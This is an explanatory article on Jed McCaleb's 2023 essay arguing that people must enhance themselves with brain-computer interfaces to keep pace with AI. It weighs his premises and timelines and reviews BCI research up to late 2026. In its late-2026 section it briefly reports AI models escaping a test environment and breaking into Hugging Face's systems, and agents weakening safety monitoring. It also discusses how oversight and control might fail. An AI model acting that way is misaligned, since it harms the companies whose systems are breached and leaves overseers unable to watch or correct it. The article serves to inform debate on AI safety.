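# Jed McCaleb's "We have to Upgrade": human enhancement to keep pace with AI

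## What does "We have to Upgrade" argue?

*We have to Upgrade* is a short essay that the American programmer and entrepreneur Jed McCaleb posted on the internet forum LessWrong on 23 March 2023. McCaleb argues that people have no good future alongside advanced AI unless they become superintelligent themselves before they lose control of it. He expects them to do this with brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a computer. He also thinks that, as of 2023, people were on course to do it too late.

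McCaleb wrote "We have to Upgrade" for the regulars of LessWrong, a forum for long-form writing on human reasoning and the risks of AI, who had been arguing about superhuman machines for more than a decade. He says at the start that he is addressing people who already share most of his view of where AI is heading, and he refers everyone else to other posts for the arguments behind his premises. The essay is therefore little more than a page long, and much of it states what seems likely to him without arguing for it.

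### McCaleb's background

McCaleb became known for his work in file sharing and then in cryptocurrency. He released the file-sharing program eDonkey2000 in 2000, turned an abandoned trading-card site into the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox in 2010, and sold it the next year. He later co-founded two payment networks with their own currencies, Ripple and (in 2014) Stellar. He told Forbes, in a profile republished by QOSHE as *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), that crypto had been "a big detour" and that he had wanted to work on AI the whole time. His donations support this account. He gave Ripple currency then worth half a million dollars to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, and joined its advisory board. In 2018 he became a donor to OpenAI.

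In 2020 McCaleb and his spouse, the biologist Seemay Chou, founded the Astera Institute, which they fund themselves. Astera backs ideas that don't clearly fit into markets or existing funding systems. Through it, McCaleb was funding work toward the technology whose arrival he was warning about, because one Astera project, Obelisk, tries to build general-purpose AI using ideas from neuroscience. The reason given in Astera's *AGI Program* is that some paths to such AI are probably safer than others.

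### The terms

McCaleb does not define his main terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do intellectual work across most fields at least as well as people can. Definitions vary, which makes any forecast of its arrival hard to check. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people want or value. Loss of control is the point after which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems, or decide their own fate. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* pointed out that a system could be aligned without being under human control, since a system far beyond human correction might still treat people well because its goals led it to.

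A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both. In April 2021, Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, showed a monkey playing a video game by thought, which requires only reading. According to the 2021 LessWrong post *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, raising someone's intelligence would also require writing signals into the brain. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means running a detailed copy of a particular person's brain on a computer.

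### Four premises and a conclusion

McCaleb letters his premises A to D. Premise A is that AGI seems inevitable. He offers no argument for it.

Premise B is that humans, "as they are now", will lose control soon after AGI arrives. McCaleb thinks people who expect to keep control see AI as one more tool and have not faced what it would mean for a machine to be intelligent. Presumably he means that an intelligent machine, unlike a tool, could make its own plans, and that these might be better than its owners' plans. The qualification "as they are now" leaves open that enhanced people might do better.

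Premise C concerns what the AI would want. McCaleb thinks it would be very hard to align AGI with human concerns because these systems are "so alien". He grants that people might align one for a while, but he doesn't see how it could stay aligned once it is much smarter than its makers and is changing on its own.

Premise D is a fallback for readers who reject B or C. It covers the case where people solve the technical problem, and AI stays under control or does what they want. McCaleb thinks humans lack the intelligence and wisdom to handle even the technology they already have. He writes that there are many amazing people and also many awful ones, who would use an obedient superintelligence to go on doing awful things with far more leverage.

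From these premises he concludes that there is no good outcome for people unless they become superintelligent. If control or alignment fails, the machines decide what happens, and if both succeed, unwise humans decide it with vastly greater power. McCaleb argues only that superintelligence is necessary for a good outcome, not that superintelligent people would be safe. Premise D commits him to wanting more than intelligence from them, since he says he does not want very powerful humans "without an increase in wisdom".

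### What an upgrade would be

"Upgrade" is McCaleb's word for enhancement on that scale. He admits he is not sure how it would work, but he sees Neuralink and Science Corporation, another company developing BCIs, as taking steps in the right direction. He also mentions uploading as an alternative that seems further off. People would also need technological ways, usable on a large scale, to deal with trauma, unmet needs and fear. This is his answer to premise D. A person who became cleverer but kept the same grudges would be more dangerous than before, so the upgrade has to improve character as well as intellect. McCaleb even asks for people who are "much more enlightened", but he names no company or line of research working on improving character.

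McCaleb ends his description by suggesting that people might become "something like the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex". The amygdala is a small structure deep in the brain that takes part in fear and other emotional reactions. It belongs to the limbic system, which is involved in feeling and drive. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, does most of what people call thinking. A neo-neo-cortex would be another layer on top of that, made of machine intelligence.

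Musk had described much the same idea to the blogger Tim Urban. Musk said that a closely connected AI would relate to a person's cortex as the cortex now relates to the limbic system. Urban's 2017 essay for Wait But Why, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, explains that people say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". In the same way, someone who had merged with an AI would say "I got it" when the AI part solved a problem, and a disagreement with the AI would feel like being in two minds.

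On this reading of McCaleb's image, the human part supplies the wants, fears and attachments, and the machine part supplies most of the intelligence. This fits a little awkwardly with a conclusion about people becoming superintelligent, because an amygdala does not become intelligent by sitting beneath a cortex, and it is hard to say that it is in charge of one. Urban, who was sympathetic, admitted that he could grasp the idea of being the AI, rather than talking to it, only for moments at a time.

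### The two estimates

McCaleb then compares how long it will take until people can upgrade with how long they will keep control. He estimates that the upgrade is about 15 years away, with "very big error bars", and that people will lose control in about six years. He is somewhat more confident in his estimate that AGI is three to four years away, and he expects the loss of control two to three years after that.

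Counted from March 2023, these figures put AGI in 2026 or 2027, the end of human control around 2029, and the upgrade around 2038. McCaleb himself concludes that the upgrade would come too late, by about nine years. He does not explain how he derived any of the numbers.

His proposals therefore aim to close the gap from either end. To speed up the upgrade, he lists AI that helps with the science, and an AGI that is good at science and stays aligned long enough to help. The hope for such an AGI draws on his concession in premise C that alignment might hold for a little while. He also wants more people, funding and status for this kind of research. Better interfaces to the AI models of the day might also make researchers more productive in the short run. If control did end after six years, these measures together would have to make the work go two and a half times as fast as he expected.

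The list of things that might prolong control is weaker, and McCaleb seems to know it, since three of the entries begin with the word "hope" and the list on the forum ends in a bare question mark. AI research might slow down, AGI might be further off than it looks, or developers might be slow to make systems agentic, meaning able to pursue goals over many steps without supervision. Several AI agents might compete with one another, which presumably would keep any one of them from taking over, or alignment might turn out fairly good in a world where defence is easier than attack. Most of these would be good luck, whereas a reader could help to bring in more money and more researchers. That is why McCaleb's practical advice is to work on BCIs, which he calls one of the most underrepresented ways to work on AI safety.

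McCaleb was less confident in the comments. When a reader objected that silicon runs much faster than living tissue, he answered that he did not think upgrading was easy and that it "might not even be possible in a way that makes it relevant". He valued the idea because it offered some hope in an otherwise bleak situation. This position is much weaker than the title. If the four premises are true and we cannot upgrade in time, then by his own reasoning there is no good outcome.

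McCaleb is worried about who will decide what happens to people, and whether those who decide will be wise enough. This differs from the more familiar argument that people need implants because machines will otherwise take their jobs. He does not mention jobs or wages, and he brings up productivity only once, as a way to speed up the research.

Musk's better-known version of the argument may be behind the confusion, because it does include a fear that people will become useless. Musk told Urban that people who failed to merge with AI would be "effectively useless or like a pet", and that a house cat's life would be a good outcome. According to Euronews (2019), he warned in July 2019 that AI could leave humanity behind even if it turned out to be benign.

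### Earlier versions of the idea

Musk had been making the case for years. He launched Neuralink in 2016, and Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) described treatments for paralysis and brain disease as a stepping stone in his plan. He had told Axios in 2018 that the ultimate goal was to "achieve a long-term symbiosis with artificial intelligence". In a 2016 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, he said that merging with AI would solve the problem of controlling it, provided anyone who wanted to merge could, because people would collectively be the AI.

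Musk told Urban that the mechanism is bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between a person and a machine. Someone typing on a phone with two thumbs is very slow by a computer's standards. Musk argued that an AI that has to wait for such slow input will act independently of people, and that the more separate it is from them, the more likely it is to turn on them. He said a faster link would bind the two together. Urban objected that a computer would still think far faster than a brain. Musk conceded that higher bandwidth would not solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct".

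Musk also saw a race between AI and human enhancement. He said people should not develop digital superintelligence too far before they could merge with it, and he had passed over genetic enhancement because a child takes twenty years to grow up. McCaleb's two estimates quantify this concern about timing. The two men disagree about how to deal with bad actors. Musk wanted to spread the power so widely that no single person could do harm on a mass scale. He argued that if everyone is Superman, one Superman with Hitler's personality matters less. McCaleb doesn't trust that spreading power widely will prevent such harm, and wants people to become wiser.

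A commenter recommended Milan Cvitkovic's essay *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* to McCaleb's readers, saying it was along the same lines, but at least part of its reasoning is different. Cvitkovic is the founder and chief executive of Integral Neurotechnologies, according to Protocol Labs' *The Transformative Power of Neurotechnology*. He argues, in one reader's restatement, that researchers who want to know whether an AI model performs some human mental operation must first define that operation, and that the best way to check the definition is to test it in human brains. Better brain recording would then help alignment researchers even if it never made anyone more intelligent.

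McCaleb opens by saying that he almost never hears his point raised in discussions of AGI. The idea was not new, and he cites Neuralink himself, but his remark is more accurate if it refers to AI safety researchers. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* describes merging with AI as "quite unpopular" in that community as a route to alignment, and repeats another forum writer's judgement that writing about BCIs in AI strategy was "mostly cursory and scattered". The most extensive treatment its author could point to was in *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who doubted that people with brain implants could compete with AI that had no human part.

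Interest was growing by the time McCaleb wrote. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a workshop on neurotechnology and alignment held two months before his essay. One commenter on the essay had started a neuroscience doctorate to work on enhancing intelligence, then left it for AI safety. The commenter reported having found a few others who thought along similar lines.

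## Do the premises support the conclusion?

McCaleb's premises come close to supporting his conclusion that people have no good future without an upgrade, but the case leans heavily on premise C, that AI will not stay aligned. His advice to work on brain-computer interfaces also needs assumptions that he does not state. With the missing steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. AGI will arrive (premise A).
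2. Soon afterwards, people as they are now will lose control of it (premise B).
3. AI that people do not control will not go on caring about what they care about (premise C).
4. So if people stay as they are and lose control, things go badly for them.
5. If people keep control, or build AI that does what they want, they are too unwise to use it well (premise D), and things go badly again.
6. So a good outcome requires people to become superintelligent.

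Premises B and C together make up one case, in which AI escapes human control. Neither is enough alone, because losing control of a benevolent machine might turn out fine, and people could manage a hostile one if they could reliably switch it off.

Premise D supports the conclusion even if B and C are both false. In this scenario people do direct the AI, but badly. A forum post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's public messaging, *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, describes how this could happen. Developers completely solve the technical problem, but each AGI does what its own creators want. Several groups end up with one, and their old rivalries continue with self-improving machines on every side. Premise D would be a reason to upgrade people even if nobody ever built AGI, since McCaleb thinks people cannot handle the technology they already have.

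Premise D does not cover the possibility that an AI is beyond anyone's control and still does what is good for people in general. Awful people could not misuse such an AI, because nobody could use it at all. Only premise C rules this out, so McCaleb's claim that there is *no* good outcome without an upgrade depends on C being true.

The last step also goes beyond the premises. If people as they are now would fail, they have to change somehow or get help, but they don't necessarily have to become superintelligent. The problem in premise D is at least as much a lack of wisdom as of intellect, and better institutions might make up for some of it.

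### What the advice assumes

Even if every step holds, McCaleb's advice makes sense only if upgrading would also make a good outcome reasonably likely.

The argument requires enhanced people to keep control. In the comments on *We have to Upgrade*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that they would soon fall behind the machines. Other commenters doubted that the person would be the one in charge. One felt that only one person can occupy a head, and suspected that this bias makes augmentation look safe. Another thought that an AI able to read someone's thoughts and stimulate their neurons had been handed its escape "on a silver platter". Someone replied that the new layer would be added slowly, so the AI would come to think the person's own thoughts. That might work for a layer that grows out of one person's thinking, but it is much less convincing for a finished AI model that a company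 has trained and then connected to a customer. McCaleb does not choose between the two.

The advice also assumes that wisdom will increase along with intelligence. McCaleb does not claim that one causes the other, and he asks for separate work on trauma and fear. But he gives a single date for the upgrade, so either greater intelligence must bring wisdom, or a second technology must be ready at the same time as the implants.

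### Objections to the premises

McCaleb could not see how alignment would last in a machine far smarter than its makers. A commenter replied that "alignment is not control" and that the machine itself would maintain its alignment. An AI that cares about people has a reason to keep caring about them, much as most parents would refuse a pill that stopped them loving their children. But the commenter was too quick to treat an AI's early restraint as a sign that it cares about people, since it might spare them at first only because it still needed them.

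A better reply for McCaleb is that AI improves largely through successors, and each generation would have to get alignment right in the next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in a passage quoted by The Decoder that if AI fully took over its own development, occasional misalignment could compound, becoming more common and harder to explain until people could no longer control it. The commenter is probably right about an AI that has good goals and knows how to pass them on, but McCaleb is worried about the machines that come before it.

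If the commenter is right, people also have less need to upgrade before they lose control, because a benevolent AI could upgrade them afterwards. Another commenter imagined a contract under which people upgrade the AI while they are smarter than it, and the AI upgrades them once it is smarter than they are. Nobody could enforce the contract by then, so this too depends on the AI's goals.

A different reader rejected premise C "for a lot of reasons" without listing them. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, gives that view some support. It calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". Evhub also considered whether to trust the values of Claude 3 Opus or those of an ordinary person, if each were given more knowledge and time to reflect, and found it a close call but leaned towards Claude. If evhub is right,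 McCaleb cannot assume that a human starting point is safer. But evhub remained very worried about future models.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude-based agents ten known failures to fix, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent worked on one failure, searching the literature, proposing a training method and trying it on a target model. The best methods reduced the failures significantly and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did less well. This is encouraging for McCaleb's hope that AI might help before humans lose control of it, but the experiment covered only failures that public tests can already measure.

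Premise C is mainly about failures that people could not measure. *Returning to ARC*, a post on alignment research, points out that even optimists expect monitoring and control to break down once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even after someone shows it to them. The post finds it plausible that all these methods will fail before AI is broadly superhuman, because they are likely to fail together. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives a reason for McCaleb's word "alien": modern engineers build enormous networks and train them on enormous amounts of data without having to understand minds. So C is too strong as a prediction about any AI, but it is quite a reasonable fear about AI that people can no longer check.

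McCaleb distrusts AI because it will be much smarter than its makers and will change on its own, but both would also be true of someone with a neo-neo-cortex. One commenter wrote that if an uploaded version of themselves decided to turn the world into paperclips, this would be just as bad as a machine doing it. The best reply came from a reader who accepted all four premises and thought that the better humans are "safely and stably aligned", and that many of them would remain safe stewards of the future even if they enhanced themselves. That may be true, but nobody has observed a person whose intelligence increased that much. If a mind can grow that far and keep its values, McCaleb also needs to explain why a well-made AI could not.

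Premise D creates another difficulty, because the awful people could upgrade too. McCaleb answers that the upgrade must include wisdom. But someone who wants power has good reason to take the intelligence and decline the therapy, and McCaleb does not say who would stop them. A better reply is that such people will get powerful AI anyway, so keeping everyone else unenhanced would not make anyone safer. That reply justifies the upgrade as a defence against bad actors, but such an upgrade may never bring the wisdom McCaleb wanted.

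Premise B drew fewer objections. One commenter argued that a superintelligence could be controlled if it kept no memory between tasks and did not plan ahead, because it would lack the information to break free. The same person expected people to fight rather than wait quietly to die. Both points have some merit, but companies have a commercial incentive to build AI without those limits, because customers want agents that can work for hours inside their software and accounts.

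### Inevitable eventually or inevitable soon

Premise A is in tension with the plan. McCaleb says that AGI seems inevitable, but he also hopes that AI research slows down and that AGI is further off than it looks. These are consistent if "inevitable" means that somebody will build AGI eventually, which is all the six steps require. The urgency comes from his separate belief that this will happen soon, and people can change the timing.

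A forum user who writes as random developer expects people to build superintelligence and lose control of it whatever happens, but still supports a pause, because ten more years for everyone alive would add up to 80 billion years of human life. The pace of AI development also seems to be partly a choice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company was already slowing parts of its development, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

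Delay is an odd reason to favor upgrading in particular, though. If governments and companies could hold AI back for a decade, alignment researchers would get that time too. McCaleb needs premise D to answer this objection. More time might solve the technical problem, but he doesn't think it would make people any wiser.

### Closing the nine-year gap

On McCaleb's central estimates, people lose control around March 2029 and can upgrade around March 2038. His ranges put the loss of control between March 2028 and March 2030, which leaves a gap of eight to ten years.

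For an upgrade to arrive by the time people lose control, either researchers would have to develop it in 60 percent less time than McCaleb expected, or people would have to keep control two and a half times as long as he expected. If both estimates shifted by the same number of years, they would meet after ten and a half years, in September 2033.

The task has become harder since he wrote. By early December 2026, about 3.7 years had passed. Even if upgrade research had kept to his schedule, about 11.3 years of work would have remained, with 2.3 years of control left. The rest of the work would have to go nearly five times as fast as scheduled.

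A later arrival of AGI could also close the gap. If people always kept control for two or three years after AGI, it would have to arrive no earlier than about 2035 or 2036. If it arrives when McCaleb said it would, people would have to keep control of it for 11 or 12 years.

McCaleb's "very big error bars" leave some chance that the upgrade comes before the loss of control, but less than they seem to, because the two dates are probably correlated. AI that is good at science would speed up brain research, but it would also bring the loss of control closer. One commenter thought that if AI had found a way to add even ten IQ points to alignment researchers' brains, "we're already dead". Another could imagine an upgrade in as little as 30 years, but almost only in worlds where people had already built superintelligence and survived it.

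For this reason, McCaleb's first lever, faster research, is weaker than it looks unless it speeds up brain science more than AI. The commenter who had left neuroscience for AI safety thought extending the delay would be easier than shortening the research, and wanted a delay of about 20 years.

### The forecasts and premises in late 2026

McCaleb's AGI forecast is the only one whose date has arrived, and it has held up well. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, inside his window of March 2026 to March 2027. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). This was his personal view, and Android Authority noted that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. Altman had said earlier that year that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to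 Gizmodo.

Brockman had a product to sell, and whether AGI has arrived depends on how it is defined. If AGI means doing intellectual work across most fields at least as well as people, there is a good case that it has arrived. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Under a stricter definition, it has not arrived. In November, the AI commentator Zvi (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that AI able to do all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. Under either definition, McCaleb's timeline was close, though a commenter in 2023 had called it short "even for AGI safety people".

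AI has also begun to do what premise C describes as evolving on its own, though people still supervise it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude was doing. It estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Work counted as led by Claude if Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. Using Claude to grade Claude's contribution may well have made the percentages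 inaccurate, but the rise over six months is too large for generous grading alone to explain.

The same figures show how people keep control at that scale. Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and about 50 of them went to human reviewers. People still set the rules and can shut the agents down, but they see very little of the work themselves.

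Premise B looks more plausible than it did in 2023, though it has not come true. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October it reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring. OpenAI also acknowledged to Axios that Astra, which its launch page calls the world's most aligned model, was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. People noticed these failures of control and could respond to them, but McCaleb predicted a larger failure after which they no longer could.

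The evidence on premise C is mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. He reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a more hopeful result that May in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). When they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score but did not help in separate audits. Some kinds of training therefore carry over to new situations, but developers cannot yet count on it. That is better than McCaleb feared for models at this level, but his claim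 was about machines much smarter than their makers.

His other dated forecasts are still unresolved. If AGI did arrive with Astra, his interval puts the loss of control between September 2028 and September 2029. Nobody can fully check the upgrade forecast until 2038, although a lack of progress would count against it sooner. Premise D has no date, and people could still be arguing about whether they are wise enough long after the other forecasts are settled.

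## Could brain-computer interfaces make people smart enough in time?

Brain-computer interfaces probably could not make people smart enough to keep pace with AI. Carl Shulman (2023) made the fullest case against the idea in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, two days after McCaleb posted his essay. He granted that enhancement could help with alignment if many people had it before AGI arrived. But he expected little from the available methods by then, and thought they would let people keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most. He argued that AI research would keep improving the AI while human brains stayed much the same, so a person joined to such a system would contribute less and less of the thinking, until the pair was basically an AI.

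Any benefit would therefore have to come from people making better early decisions, above all about how to align the first AGI. Shulman's enhanced people would have one good chance to do this before the machines overtook them. This is a much smaller role than McCaleb had in mind, because he wanted people to become superintelligent and stay in charge.

Shulman doubted that a BCI would help much even with that. He thought the bottleneck was the speed of human thought, not the bandwidth of communication, and that an AGI that wanted to help would understand ordinary speech very well. He also thought large gains would be hard to achieve in adults, because much of the variation in people's abilities arises in early brain development, partly through genes active then. He did see a possible use for implants in reading minds or changing motives, which could help people keep control without making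 them smarter. For example, American and Chinese leaders might use them to check that each was telling the truth about a treaty on AGI.

The strongest evidence for BCIs is that they can give someone a faster link to a computer. That might not make the person think better, and someone who did think better could still be far behind AI.

### A faster link to a computer

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice. They worked out how much information people produce in tasks they perform very fast. A typist doing 120 words a minute hits about ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded gave a similar figure, although it uses the hands differently. The senses take in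 about a billion bits per second.

If Zheng and Meister are right, a faster connection between brain and computer would not help much, because the person has little more to send. They predicted that Musk would communicate through an implant at about the same 10 bits per second. This supports Shulman against Musk's argument about bandwidth. It is weaker evidence about thinking itself, since the estimate measures people's behavior and not everything their brains process to produce that behavior.

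Implants have not yet reached that limit. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI in neural implants, describes a 2023 system by Willett and colleagues for people who cannot speak. It recorded 192 channels from areas of the brain that control speech movements. A neural network turned the signals into probable speech sounds, and a language model turned those into sentences. The system produced 62 words a minute, or about five bits per second by the typist's measure before allowing for errors, and got 23.8 percent of the words wrong. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported about 97.5 percent accuracy in another patient, at 32 words a minute.

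Most other aids for people with severe speech disorders allow 10 to 15 words a minute, so these systems are a very large improvement for their users. But a healthy person can already talk faster than these systems allow.

### Better thinking

The best-measured evidence that brain stimulation can improve thinking concerns memory, and most of it comes from patients who already had electrodes implanted because of epilepsy. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus, which helps form memories, while eight patients memorised pictures. They modelled the firing patterns that went with successful memory, then stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns. The patients' memory scores rose about 35 percent over their own baseline.

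Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues tested a different method that year on 25 patients who were learning lists of words. When their system detected that a patient was likely to fail to store a word, it stimulated the temporal cortex. Recall improved by about 15 percent. In 2023 they reported a gain of about 19 percent in eight people with traumatic brain injuries.

These effects are real, but the studies were small and the tasks narrow. A device that corrects memory lapses may also leave a person's best performance unchanged. None of the studies tested whether healthy people became better at solving unfamiliar problems, which is much closer to what McCaleb's plan depends on.

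Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to amplify human intelligence, doubts that connecting a brain to a computer is the best way to improve thinking. Writing as tsvibt in *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022), he judged that sending text straight into the brain would probably be much like listening to an audiobook. Some data that the senses handle badly, such as the internal activity of a capable neural network, might be worth sending. But he explains in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that programmers do not know which computations would be useful to a brain.

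His alternative is to connect parts of the brain to each other. Electrodes would detect neurons firing in one area, and wires would carry the signals to electrodes that excite neurons in another. The brain would learn to use the new connections, so nobody would have to program them. About half of the human brain is white matter, the long insulated fibres that link distant areas, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's. Benson-Tilsen takes this as a sign that more long-distance connections would have been useful, but the brain had no room for them. Wires might carry the same signals in less space.

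McCaleb lists reasons why brain-computer interfaces might fail to make people smarter. An adult brain may already have all the connections it can use, or the limit may be how a person has learned to think. He calls the whole proposal speculation and recommends a lot of animal testing before anyone tries it in humans.

### How many connections are needed

An electrode reads the brain by detecting the small electrical change when a nearby neuron fires. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Vance describes in *The Merge* how a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, right against the neurons. Software translates the signals from Arbaugh's intended movements into cursor movements.

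Writing to the brain means passing current through an electrode to excite the neurons around it. This is crude compared with how neurons signal to each other. A neuron can affect its neighbours differently at different synapses, and the receiving neuron often sends signals back, which may be important for learning. tsvibt was unsure whether electrodes could also send inhibitory signals to quiet neurons.

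Electrodes also kill some of the tissue they enter. Engineers use the term "butcher number" for the number of neurons destroyed for each one recorded. Science Corporation's *Biohybrid neural interfaces* gives the example of destroying 10,000 cells to record from 1,000, a butcher number of 10. The company thinks this damage could be acceptable for someone with a serious injury, but that it makes scaling up very hard.

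Benson-Tilsen estimates that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and makes an informed guess that a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million. The damage at that scale depends heavily on the electrodes. The organisers of a January 2023 workshop on neurotechnology put the butcher number (neurons destroyed per neuron recorded) at about 200 for the Utah array, an older type of implant, and about 2.5 for the thinner Neuropixels probe. With one neuron per channel, a million channels would destroy 200 million neurons at the Utah array's rate, more than 1 percent of the roughly 16 billion in the human cortex. At the Neuropixels rate they would destroy 2.5 million, less than 0.02 percent. That loss might be tolerable if it were spread out, but nobody knows whether the Neuropixels rate would hold for a million channels in a living person.

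For scale, the corpus callosum, which joins the two halves of the brain, has about 250 million nerve fibres. An implant with 1,000 channels, roughly what Neuralink had achieved by 2023, has one channel for every 250,000 of them. Even the million connections in Benson-Tilsen's estimate would be one for every 250.

Stanford Medicine's *Silicon Chips on the Brain* describes a newer implant, BISC, that lies on the surface of the brain. It has 65,536 electrodes, but it can record from only 1,024 channels at once and has 16,384 channels for stimulation, or one for about every 15,000 fibres. A device's electrode count can therefore overstate how much information it carries.

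The comparison may still exaggerate the problem, because the brain does not seem to need all those fibres. Researchers at UC Santa Barbara and their collaborators found that a small intact part of the corpus callosum can be enough to keep the brain's two halves fully integrated. But those fibres had an advantage over any implant, because they joined two halves that had developed together.

### The case for fewer channels

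One forum commenter guessed that tens of thousands of connections between a brain and a machine might be enough. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, passes only about 12,000 numbers from each layer to the next for each token (a word or piece of a word). A brain and a machine might be able to exchange a lot of information through a similarly narrow channel.

The analogy is suggestive, but it leaves out the training. GPT-3's layers were trained together on an enormous amount of text, so each could use what the layer before it produced. A brain and an implant would have to learn to use each other's signals from scratch, and those signals would be much less precise.

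tsvibt gives a better reason to think that a small number might matter. Tens of thousands of connections would add little between areas that already share millions, but they could have a large effect between areas with almost none. For example, signals from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and abstract thought, might go to the visual cortex. The visual system could then look for patterns in the person's own thinking. Nobody knows whether it would find anything useful there.

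Devices that stay outside the brain would avoid the butcher number. One hope is electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. A computer could change what a person sees and hears in response to their brain waves. This would require no surgery, and experiments would be much quicker. But Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) points out that EEG gives a blurred picture because of how electric fields spread, and that millions of extra sensors would not fix this.

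Aleph, which is developing its own brain interface, uses ultrasound instead. Active neurons draw more blood, and sound waves scatter off the red blood cells. In June 2026 the company published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull. It thinks the method could record a million separate points, each less than a millimetre across, which would cover far more of the brain than electrodes do. But a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, so ultrasound in this form would not pick out single neurons. Blood flow also changes much more slowly than neurons fire, and the image does not show that ultrasound can write useful information back to the brain.

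### The state of the field in late 2026

In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, a trial meant to gather evidence for eventual approval. The company counted more than 30 participants to date, and people with the paralysing disease ALS may be eligible for the new trial. The implant is still experimental, as Silverman explains in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

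IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* reports that Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, aims to put an implant in an "otherwise healthy person" by 2030. The company is also working on Blindsight, which would at least write to the brain, by sending images directly into the visual cortex of blind people. It expected its first Blindsight patient by the end of 2026. But giving a healthy person an implant would be much easier than making that person more intelligent.

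In January 2026, OpenAI invested in a different approach when it joined the first funding round of Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. Merge wants to combine ultrasound with proteins that make neurons' activity easier to detect. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says the two organisations will work together on AI models for the research.

The company raised $252 million, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, but most of the technology cannot yet be used in a medical device. No existing gene therapy, for instance, could spread the proteins widely enough through the brain. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, expects the work to take "many years".

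As of early December 2026, nobody had shown that an implant could raise a healthy person's general intelligence. McCaleb wanted more money and status for BCI research, and it has gained both since 2023, but the results so far mainly concern restoring lost abilities.

### Specialists' rankings

The January 2023 workshop tried to compare ways in which neurotechnology might help with alignment. Sixteen technical researchers and other specialists met for two hours. They sorted their ideas into six groups:

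- using BCIs to extract human knowledge
- enhancing people with neurotechnology
- studying how human values form
- cyborgism, or closer cooperation between people and AI
- whole brain emulation
- using brain signals to reward an AI during training

The participants then split up to rank the six groups of approaches by how long they would take, how feasible they were, and how much they would help if they succeeded. The approaches they ranked as most useful for alignment also tended to rank as slowest and least feasible. Cyborgism was an exception, because they expected it to be slow and difficult but not especially useful.

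This is weak evidence. With only six items, moving one or two could change the pattern, and participants chose which ranking to work on. Nobody chose to rank the costs, so the organisers quickly did it themselves. Participants ranked the options for time on the assumption that neuroscience would progress very well. Most importantly, a ranking compares the options with one another, so it cannot show whether any would be ready before AGI. The workshop is better read as a record of where some interested specialists expected difficulties. One of its organisers, Sumner Norman, went on to co-found Merge Labs.

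### Fifteen years or essentially never

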